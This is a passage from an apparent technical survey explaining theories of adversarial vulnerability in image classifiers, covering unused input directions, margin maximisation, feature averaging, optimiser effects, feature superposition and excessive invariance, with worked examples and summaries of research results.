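A linear classifier is trained on two examples, (1, 0) from class A and (−1, 0) from class B. It gives each input the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score favours class A. Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input. Both training inputs have a zero in second place, so w₁ grows while w₂ keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.5, the meaningless input (0, 20) gets a score of 10, and the classifier assigns it to class A with a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−10)), or 99.995%.

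Here, w₂ is a surplus parameter because w₁ alone can separate the two examples. Without w₂, the input (0, 20) would get a score of 0 and a confidence of 50%. Starting w₂ at 0 would have the same effect, so the error depends on both a surplus parameter and its non-zero starting value. Gradient descent contributes only by leaving w₂ unchanged, with or without random batches.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in two-layer ReLU networks. They assumed the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, as the two examples above lie on a line. This leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused, and training the first layer leaves its weights in those directions at their random starting values.

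Suppose that k of the network's m hidden units are active at some training input. With high probability, the output's slope in the unused directions is at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

which is 0.35 if half the units are active and half the directions are unused. A change in one of these directions contains no information about the class, but it can still alter the label. Melamed and colleagues proved that a single direction works for every input in the subspace. The change needed is roughly as large as the network's output at that input, if fixed fractions of the units and directions are active and unused. Training practically stops once the output on the hardest examples reaches about (log d)², whereas the inputs have a length of about √d, so in high enough dimensions the change is relatively tiny.

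This second result requires far more unused directions than hidden units. With 3,072 input dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, the condition allows at most about eight hidden units, even if nearly every direction is unused. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof, and the bound on the slope does not depend on the condition.

Real images nearly satisfy the theorem's assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the variation lies in 216 of the 3,072 directions, and in MNIST it lies in 153 of 784. Static varies equally in all directions, so about 93% of its variation lies outside CIFAR-10's 216. A network's response to static may therefore depend largely on weights that photographs constrain only weakly. The theorem does not cover this case, however, because photographs vary a little in the other directions, so training has some effect on those weights.

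One simple remedy is to start from smaller weights. Cutting their variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) reduces the slope in the unused directions to at most 1/√d, so an attacker needs a change about as long as the input itself. Another is weight decay, which multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. In the two-weight example, with a step size η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005, 78,000 steps shrink w₂ from 0.5 to about 0.01, which lowers the confidence on (0, 20) to 55%.

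Smaller starting weights and weight decay both leave gradient descent and the number of parameters unchanged, but neither is a complete remedy. Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. Smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with changes in the unused directions or with unrestricted changes, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 directions. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified noise with high confidence when trained with weight decay.

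### When the largest margin is fragile

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, traced a second kind of fragility to margin maximisation, the best-understood implicit bias of gradient descent. This fragility is in the directions that the data do use, so leftover starting weights cannot explain it.

They start from a theorem about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random batches. Suppose that it has reached a low enough cross-entropy loss to classify every training example correctly. From then on the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches a solution of this problem:

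minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ is the full list of parameters, N is the network's output, and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The solution gives every example a large enough score with the shortest possible θ, which is equivalent to maximising the margin for a θ of fixed length. Gradient flow is guaranteed only to reach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

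For a linear classifier without a constant term, the shortest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, so maximising the margin maximises robustness. In a two-layer network the two goals can conflict, as an example from Vardi and colleagues shows. The example has d training inputs, half in each class, each of length √d and at right angles to the others. Two networks fit them, each with one hidden unit per example. Unit j computes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, and the output layer adds or subtracts the result according to the label of example j.

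| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Constant | −1 | 0 |
| Output on training examples | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| Squared length of each unit's parameters | 2 + 4/d | 1 + 1/d |
| Change that reverses the label | at least √d/2 | 2√2 is enough |

With 3,072 dimensions, √d/2 is about 28 and 2√2 is about 2.8, while each input has length 55. The first network is robust because the constant of −1 keeps each unit well below its threshold for every example but its own. In the second network, every example lies exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so an attacker can switch on half the units at once by adding a little of each example from the opposite class. Margin maximisation favours the second network because the total squared length of its parameters is about half that of the first.

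The general theorem covers n training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles. If p is the largest overlap (inner product) between any two of them, n can be at most about d / (3(p + 1)). The network can have any number of hidden units. If each class has a fixed share of the examples, a change of order

√(d/n)

reverses the label of every training example, although a robust network with one unit per example would withstand changes of order √d. With about √d random inputs, the fragile distance grows roughly as d^(1/4). For d = 10,000 that is 10, compared with an input length of 100, if constants and logarithms are ignored.

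Every solution that meets the KKT conditions is fragile because, under these conditions, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. The proof subtracts a small multiple of every positive example from the input and adds the same multiple of every negative one. For an input with a positive label, it has three steps:

1. The network's output on the original input is exactly 1, the smallest value the problem allows.
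2. The change does not increase the input to any unit that adds to the output.
3. The change strengthens the units that subtract from the output, by at least 2 in total, so the output falls to −1 or below.

Reversing the signs of the change fools the network on inputs with a negative label. The direction of the change depends only on the training data, so the same change works on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach. This may be one reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

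Surplus parameters don't cause this fragility or prevent it. Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units in experiments with as many random inputs as dimensions, and the input change needed to reverse the labels stayed almost the same size. The law of robustness shows that a smooth fit to noisy data needs many parameters, but here networks with enough of them still ended up fragile. In other experiments, moving inputs in the direction given by the theorem also reversed the labels with far more training examples than the theorem allows. But the experiments used random labels and continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, well past the point where ordinary training stops.

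### Clusters and averaged features

The theorem shows only that the training examples are easy to alter, and it holds only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits by considering data that form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are √d long and nearly at right angles to each other, and the training set can contain many examples of each cluster.

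"The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias" (2023) proves that the implicit bias of gradient flow makes a network accurate but fragile when the data form k clusters in d dimensions. The trained network classifies new examples almost perfectly, however many units it has. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change to the input of order √(d/k) is enough to reverse the network's label for nearly every new example. A network with one unit per cluster would be just as accurate, and reversing its labels would take a change of more than √d/8.

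Suppose that one class contains cars, ships and lorries, while the other contains cats, dogs and frogs. Near a picture of a car, the robust network's score depends only on how much the picture resembles a car. The trained network's score also depends on how much it resembles each of the other five. An attacker can make the picture slightly less like a ship or a lorry and slightly more like each of the animals, and the small effects on the score add up.

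Neither the data nor the high dimension forces this outcome, because when the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and withstands changes of order √d. However, √d is much larger than √(d/k) only when there are many clusters, and Frei and colleagues' conditions limit their number. With 3,072 dimensions, centres exactly at right angles, and examples typically about 1 away from their centre, the conditions allow at most nine clusters. With nine, the trained network would be about three times as fragile as necessary, ignoring constants. Tighter clusters raise the limit, to about 300 when each cluster shrinks almost to a point.

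These results describe where training ends if it continues forever. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Averaging*, instead followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps from very small starting weights. They proved that each hidden unit's weights become nearly proportional to the average of the cluster centres in one class, which they call feature averaging. The network is again accurate on new examples but fails under changes of order √(d/k), about 1/√k the size that the best network could withstand.

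Their proof assumes a dimension of at least the order of k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. But the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten artificial clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and again when they retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes.

Li and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a similar network on more detailed labels, so that it predicted each input's cluster instead of its class. Each unit learned a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood changes of order √d. Other weights would have fitted the detailed labels equally well but been fragile, so in this case the implicit bias of gradient descent favoured the robust solution.

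More detailed labels also helped deep networks. ResNet-18 networks trained with all ten CIFAR-10 labels were more robust at telling the two groups apart than networks trained with only the two group labels. MNIST networks showed the same benefit when telling odd digits from even ones. But ordinary classifiers already train with ten or a thousand labels and are still fragile.

### Weak patterns in many places

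Gradient descent can also favour a fragile pattern because the pattern occurs in many parts of an image. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, modelled an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear. Most of the others contain a faint texture, which an attacker can replace with the texture of another class. A network could classify the images by either feature, but only the strong feature would still indicate the correct class after an attack.

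Li and Li proved that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the textures. The units in their two-layer convolutional network respond to weak inputs in proportion to the cube of the input, so how fast the network learns a feature early in training depends on the sum of the cubes of the feature's strengths over all patches. One ear of strength 5 contributes 125, while 1,000 texture patches of strength 1 contribute 1,000, so the network learns the texture faster.

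This could explain why networks rely on invisible patterns, such as those in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, even when visible ones are available. But the proof assumes that the textures are common enough to dominate what the network learns, so the result depends as much on the data as on the algorithm. Li and Li also proved that adversarial training, which changes the training examples, strengthens the robust features and suppresses the fragile ones in the same network, also with gradient descent. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN agreed with the theory.

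### Changing the activation function

If gradient descent were the whole cause, changing one formula inside the network should not help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, returned to clustered data and replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. For an input x of length 1 and a unit with weights w, the output is

ReLU(w·x) × cos(w, x)^(p−1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

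Suppose a class has six clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. The cosine between their average direction and each centre is 1/√6, or about 0.41. With p = 3, a unit pointing in the average direction gives a sixth of its ordinary ReLU response to an example at any centre, while a unit pointing at one centre keeps its full response to an example there. Units therefore tend to turn towards individual centres.

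Min and Vidal calculated how much change to an input each kind of solution can withstand when there are K clusters whose centres have length 1. The limit is about 1/√K for a classifier that uses class averages, which is 0.32 with ten clusters and 0.1 with a hundred. For a classifier that uses individual centres, the limit is about 0.71.

They proved these limits for the two classifiers but only conjectured that training produces those classifiers. A partial analysis of the early training steps and an experiment with 2,000 hidden units and ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions support the conjecture. In the experiment, the most influential units pointed at the two class averages when p = 1 and at individual cluster centres when p = 3. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU in their own setting.

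The polynomial version of the ReLU also improved robustness on real images that do not fit the assumptions. Min and Vidal trained 500-unit networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using ordinary starting weights and the Adam optimiser. Robustness rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly higher than with the ReLU. The number of parameters and the optimiser stayed the same, so the improvement came from the activation function. Gradient descent alone is not enough to explain the fragility of these networks.

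### How long a robust solution takes

Even when the implicit bias leads to the best boundary, training may not reach it in a reasonable time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units trained on two examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each example.

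They proved that gradient descent approaches this boundary once it has classified both examples correctly with a low enough loss. After t steps the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The top of the fraction settles at a value that depends on the starting parameters, and the bottom grows only like ln t. The distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, except for special starting values that make the top approach zero.

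If the boundary is 0.1 from its best position after 1,000 steps, halving the distance takes about a million steps and halving it again takes about a trillion. Convergence was often even slower in simulations with common kinds of starting weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only two-unit networks.

Gradient descent has this weakness even when training has no surplus of attractive but fragile solutions. The weakness also limits how far the theorems on margin maximisation apply, because training may stop long before the network reaches the solution they describe. The finite-time proof of feature averaging avoids this problem, but only for the special data it assumes.

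### How far the two-layer theorems reach

The proofs that link margin maximisation to fragility all concern two-layer networks, although the theorem that gradient flow maximises the margin also covers some deeper ReLU networks. Most of these proofs also assume that clusters or examples are nearly at right angles to one another, which describes photographs poorly. The experiments with ResNet-18 suggest that feature averaging occurs in the last layers of deeper networks, but do not establish how much of their fragility it causes.

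The proofs compare the trained network with a robust one that the researchers built by hand. They do not show that gradient descent finds less robust networks than a random choice among those that fit the data, because robust networks may be very rare. The results on random networks even suggest that training can improve robustness. A random network typically changes its label when the input moves by about 1/√d of its length, where d is the input dimension. Min and Vidal's averaged classifier withstands moves of almost 1/√K of the input's length, where K is the number of clusters. K is smaller than d, so the averaged classifier is more robust. This comparison is imperfect because random networks do not usually fit the data.

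The theorems on margins and clusters are also about small changes to an input that the network classifies correctly, so they do not explain why a network classifies static with near-total confidence. The result on unused directions is more relevant, because those directions include most of the ways static differs from photographs.

### Does the randomness in SGD matter?

Gradient flow has no random batches, so the fragility in these theorems does not depend on random batches. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a deep network needs them to do well on new photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images at every step, and reached a test accuracy of 95.68%, about the same as a strong SGD baseline. This training still included random changes to the images, such as cropping. Without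 these changes, the steps had no random element, and accuracy was still above 95%.

Simply enlarging the batches was not enough. Geiping and colleagues trained for more steps, limited the size of the gradient and added a penalty to replace the implicit bias of small batches. Earlier work had shown that SGD with step size η behaves approximately as if the loss contained an extra term:

L(θ) + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L(θ; B)‖² over the batches B

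The extra term is large when the gradients on individual batches are large, even if they cancel on average, so it can discourage such solutions without random batches. Geiping and colleagues showed that randomness is not essential for accuracy, but they did not measure robustness or confidence on noise, so their full-batch networks could have been more or less fragile than those trained with SGD.

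The starting weights can matter more than the random batches. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that SGD from random starting weights reaches a solution with a nearly maximal margin. When the researchers instead trained the network first on random labels and then on the true ones, SGD reached a solution that fitted the training data but did badly on new images. The randomness in SGD therefore did not reliably keep it away from bad solutions.

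*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains why a network can get stuck in this way. When the loss on every training example is at its minimum, every batch has a gradient of zero, so random batches no longer move the weights. The researchers started from such a solution, which had a perfect training score and 48% test accuracy. When they added random noise to the labels during training, the network escaped and came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy that SGD reached from a random start. Label noise can therefore change which solution training selects. These experiments measured accuracy, so their results may not carry over to robustness.

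Adversarial training in a much simpler model gives more direct evidence on robustness. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies a model that passes a single weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed function, with data from two bell-shaped clusters. Each SGD step uses one new example, altered within a fixed distance to increase the loss as much as possible. As the number of dimensions grows, the error on altered inputs approaches a curve predicted by ordinary differential equations, so different random runs become practically identical.

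In high dimensions, the random choice of batches stops mattering, but SGD is still not equivalent to gradient descent without noise, because how it takes its steps can still affect the solution. For least-squares regression with a single cluster, Sabelli showed that adversarial training with SGD behaves like ordinary SGD with a changing step size and a changing penalty on large weights. If training converges, the final weights match those from a regression with a fixed penalty of that kind, whose strength the step size can influence.

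This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that combining separately trained networks barely reduced their errors on adversarial examples. But Sabelli's model has one layer and covers only adversarial training, so it cannot settle the question for ordinary deep networks.

### SGD compared with Adam

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) tests whether SGD itself favours fragile solutions by comparing it with Adam and RMSProp, two adaptive methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight. The researchers trained networks on seven image datasets, tried a wide range of step sizes for each method and selected the model with the highest validation accuracy.

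The three methods gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the SGD networks were clearly more accurate on images with random noise and under two kinds of adversarial attack. Tests with vision transformers and on sound recordings gave consistent results. If SGD's preference among solutions were unusually harmful, the usual alternatives should have done better.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to directions that the data barely constrain, as in the two-weight example. They describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Removing some frequencies from the training images hardly affected accuracy on ordinary test images, so the training labels barely constrain how a network responds to those frequencies. Networks trained with adaptive methods were more sensitive to changes in those frequencies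 than networks trained with SGD.

Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, shows how an optimiser can create such sensitivity. It uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In the earlier linear model, with the single training input (1, 2) and the target 5, gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and ends at the weights (1, 2), leaving the output on the new input (2, −1) at 0. From the same start, sign descent raises both weights equally and ends near (1.67, 1.67). This changes the output on the new input to 1.67, although nothing in the training example justifies the change.

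The sign-descent weights are also slightly longer, 2.36 compared with 2.24. In a linear regression model, longer weights allow an input change of a given length to have a larger effect on the output. Ma and colleagues proved that sign descent leads to longer weights than gradient descent in a three-dimensional problem that imitates the frequencies of natural images. In their deep networks, Adam and RMSProp often produced larger Lipschitz constants, meaning steeper functions, than SGD did. An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), analysed a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017. It showed that SGD's solution is more robust than that of adaptive methods, whether the attacker has a limit on the total length of the change or on the change to each input value.

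The choice of optimiser therefore affects fragility, and in these comparisons SGD produces the less fragile networks, though they still fail under small adversarial changes. Ma and colleagues did not test fooling images, so their comparison does not show whether SGD also reduces confidence on images that people do not recognise.

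## 2022–2026: features that share directions

The comparisons of optimisers measured only a network's final answers. Research on how layers store information offers a more direct account of hallucinated features, attributing them to layers having too few dimensions for the features they represent rather than to networks having too many parameters.

A layer with m units outputs m numbers, so its state is a point in an m-dimensional space. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space, and that the point lies further along that direction when the feature is stronger. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up part of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls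 this kind of storage "superposition" and the unwanted part of the reading "interference".

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions most evenly if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer's state is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies this state by the feature's direction. The overlap between any two directions (their inner product) is −0.5, so

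reading of feature 3 = x₃ − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both present, their readings drop to 0.5 each, and when all three are present, every reading is zero.

The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. With three independent features, two or more occur together in 0.7% of inputs if each is present in 5% of inputs, and in 50% if each is present in half.

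An attacker's inputs need not follow these frequencies. Setting x₁ and x₂ to −1 gives feature 3 a reading of 1 even though x₃ is zero. Features are never negative in natural inputs, so training never penalised this error.

### How a detector can respond to nothing

Large layers can have many small overlaps. Suppose that 200 features each overlap by 0.05 with the direction for fur. A photograph that contains three of them at full strength adds 0.15 to the fur reading. The network can remove this by subtracting 0.2 before the ReLU, which leaves a response of 0.8 to real fur. But an input with a faint trace of all 200, each at a tenth of full strength, adds

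200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1

and so produces the same response as real fur. People would see no fur in it, and perhaps nothing they recognise. The arithmetic is that of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, applied to features instead of pixels. Activation maximisation, the search behind feature visualisation, could easily end at such an input because it rewards anything that raises the reading.

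Some odd responses have causes other than interference. Two features can have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the layer's units. Each unit then responds to both features, although the next layer can still read them separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that units with several unrelated meanings also arise in networks with spare capacity.

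### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x and then restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b holds a constant for each feature. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. When features were usually present, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The same network without the ReLU never stored features in overlapping directions, because it could not filter out the interference between them.

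"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) tested robustness by changing the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient searches for attacks often failed because a ReLU that outputs zero has zero gradient, so the paper calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

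The geometry suggests why. If n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, an input change of fixed length can move the reading of one feature √(n/m) times as far as it could if the directions didn't overlap, ignoring the ReLU. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the reading can move 2.2 times as far, so the squared error can be five times as large.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the vulnerability can remain with unlimited data, because storing rare features in superposition is then still the best way to lower the loss. This is a problem for both explanations, since a network in this case can be vulnerable without having more parameters than the data can determine, and without SGD choosing badly among equally good solutions. But they are hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them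 without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were present from 10% to 100% of the time. With Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs.

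Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the models look more robust, not less. They also trained models on attacked inputs while keeping the features equally rare. These models stored fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool, often by more than expected from the drop in superposition. They conclude that the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the number of features.

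### A classifier with too few dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier whose inputs are pieces of evidence for k classes. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so it can be recalculated after any attack. The network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and computes one logit per class from that representation. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

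Let E be the matrix that does the squeezing, and let w_a and w_b be the directions for classes a and b. A change δ to the input alters the difference between the two logits by

(w_a − w_b) · Eδ

For a change of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). If the class directions overlap, the best attack also changes the evidence for other classes. The attacks found by gradient search were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. That match alone is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlaps.

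Varying the crowding gives better evidence. The table shows the accuracy under attack for two widths of the squeezed layer.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. However, the number of classes increases along each row of the table, which also makes the problem harder.

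The toy classifier may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. When classes appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear together in a fixed ring-like pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The starting weights therefore determine the arrangement when the data allow several, as the overparameterisation hypothesis would predict, but patterns in the data can also determine it.

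### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10 they varied this layer from 2 to 10 dimensions. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions, and match is the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and new labels. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255.

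| Dimensions | Overlap | Match | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, noise, blur and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

With a narrow layer, attacks follow the overlaps between class directions. An attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from those overlaps. The same pattern appeared in two other network designs.

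Giving the classes ten dimensions brought the overlap close to 0.11, the value for ten directions as far apart as possible, but raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 percentage points. Of the images that the network normally got right, it still got 15% right under attack, compared with 20% for two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues stress that accuracy on noisy and blurred images tracked ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack did not, so the fragility is not just a general loss of ability. That seems right, but the same figures show that crowding among the class directions is not the main reason these networks are fragile. Crowding in earlier layers could still be the main reason, since those layers may store many more features than there are classes.

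Gorton and Lewis looked at those earlier layers in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a long list of candidates. For a given number of active features, it rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition in the adversarially trained networks and say they know of no other explanation.

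Adversarial images also activated more of the candidate features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a many-step attack, as expected if attacks combine many small overlaps, but only to 128 under the one-step FGSM attack. A higher count might instead mean that the autoencoder represents unusual images poorly. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they rely on indirect measures and could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the network's fragility superposition explains.

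### Too many parameters and too few dimensions

The overparameterisation explanation is that networks have too much freedom, while the superposition explanation is that they have too little space. Both can be true of the same network, because it can have more parameters than training examples but fewer dimensions than features.

The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformer had tens of millions of parameters, or hundreds for each of its 45,000 training images, but only two dimensions in which to separate ten classes. The standard ResNet-18 separates 1,000 ImageNet classes in 512 dimensions. Adding a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs would give it 262,144 more weights but no more dimensions in which to separate the classes.

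The two accounts predict different effects of network size. If surplus parameters cause the fragility, any enlargement should make a network more fragile. If crowding is the cause, widening a layer should help unless the network fills the new space with more features, and adding layers of the same width should have little effect. The modest gains from width in earlier experiments fit the second prediction better, although they have other possible explanations. Stevinson and colleagues expect crowding to persist in larger networks because these also learn more features.

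Training can limit how many dimensions a network uses, even in a wide layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer on CIFAR-10. As they increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the match between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The networks kept all their parameters, so the change came from how training used them. The training method may therefore play a role, but through an explicit penalty rather than an implicit bias of SGD. The stronger match doesn't establish that the networks became easier to fool.

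### Cause or side effect?

Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples. Softmax regression on MNIST has 784 input dimensions for ten classes, more than enough to give each class its own direction, and FGSM still fooled it almost every time. Random networks are also vulnerable to them, though they have learned no features. Stevinson and colleagues accept this and claim only that superposition is sufficient. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so removing one weakness may expose another.

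The drop in superposition after adversarial training also does not show that the drop made the networks robust. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features, however rare the features were. Ordinary training kept all 100 in the two settings with the rarest features. Adversarial training may therefore discard fragile features first, and superposition may fall because the network has fewer features left to store.

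The design made this outcome likely, because the attacks had a length of roughly 1 while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore outweigh any weak feature the network kept. The robust network still used superposition, storing 30 features in 20 dimensions.

In other networks, adversarial training had the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but counted features by their share p of the total activation:

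effective features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The feature count is higher when shares are more even, so two features with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dividing the count by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. Adversarial training as much as doubled the count on two-class problems and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. On MNIST, the count fell in single-layer networks with 8 to 32 units and rose in those with 128 to 512.

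Bereska and colleagues conclude that the results contradict a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by gaining features, while a crowded one does so by losing some. Their feature count and Gorton and Lewis's measure both depend on how well an autoencoder recovers the features, so neither result is decisive. A network could also store more features and be less vulnerable if the features were better arranged.

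A decisive experiment would change the overlaps in a trained classifier while keeping its features, training data and accuracy on photographs the same. Adversarial training does not do this because it also changes which features the network learns. Shi and colleagues note that even the toy classifier with no successful attacks had more dimensions, so it did not isolate the effect of the overlaps. Some overlap is unavoidable while features outnumber dimensions, but a single feature can be kept free of it. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction in their toy classifier at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

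The equivalent test in an image classifier would give fur a direction that no other feature shares and leave the other features unchanged. Attacks on the fur detector should then require larger changes to the image, while attacks on other detectors should require no more than before. Unrecognisable images that made the detector hallucinate fur should no longer activate it, but photographs of fur still should.

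Separating the effects of dimensions and parameters would take another experiment, for which Shi and colleagues describe a possible method. Kong and colleagues split each unit into several with fewer connections, which widened the network without adding non-zero parameters. Accuracy improved, and splitting the units at random worked almost as well. If the wider networks also proved harder to fool and less confident about noise, the shortage of dimensions would be a better explanation than the surplus of parameters.

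## 2019–2026: how much of image space a network confidently claims

Overlapping feature directions may explain why a detector responds to one strange input, but not how many such inputs there are. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a classifier assigns each class a region of image space far larger than the class's examples occupy. To study these regions, later researchers first found very different images that a network treats as the same, then estimated how many dimensions the regions have.

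### Different pictures with identical logits

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten logits, and many images must therefore share the same logits. This is useful when the images differ only in lighting or background. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks are also invariant to differences that change what a picture shows, and called this excessive invariance.

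Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It has as many outputs as the image has pixel values, but only one output per class serves as a logit, and the rest do not affect the label. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards to get the image that produces this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. They also used a gradient search to find similar pairs of images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

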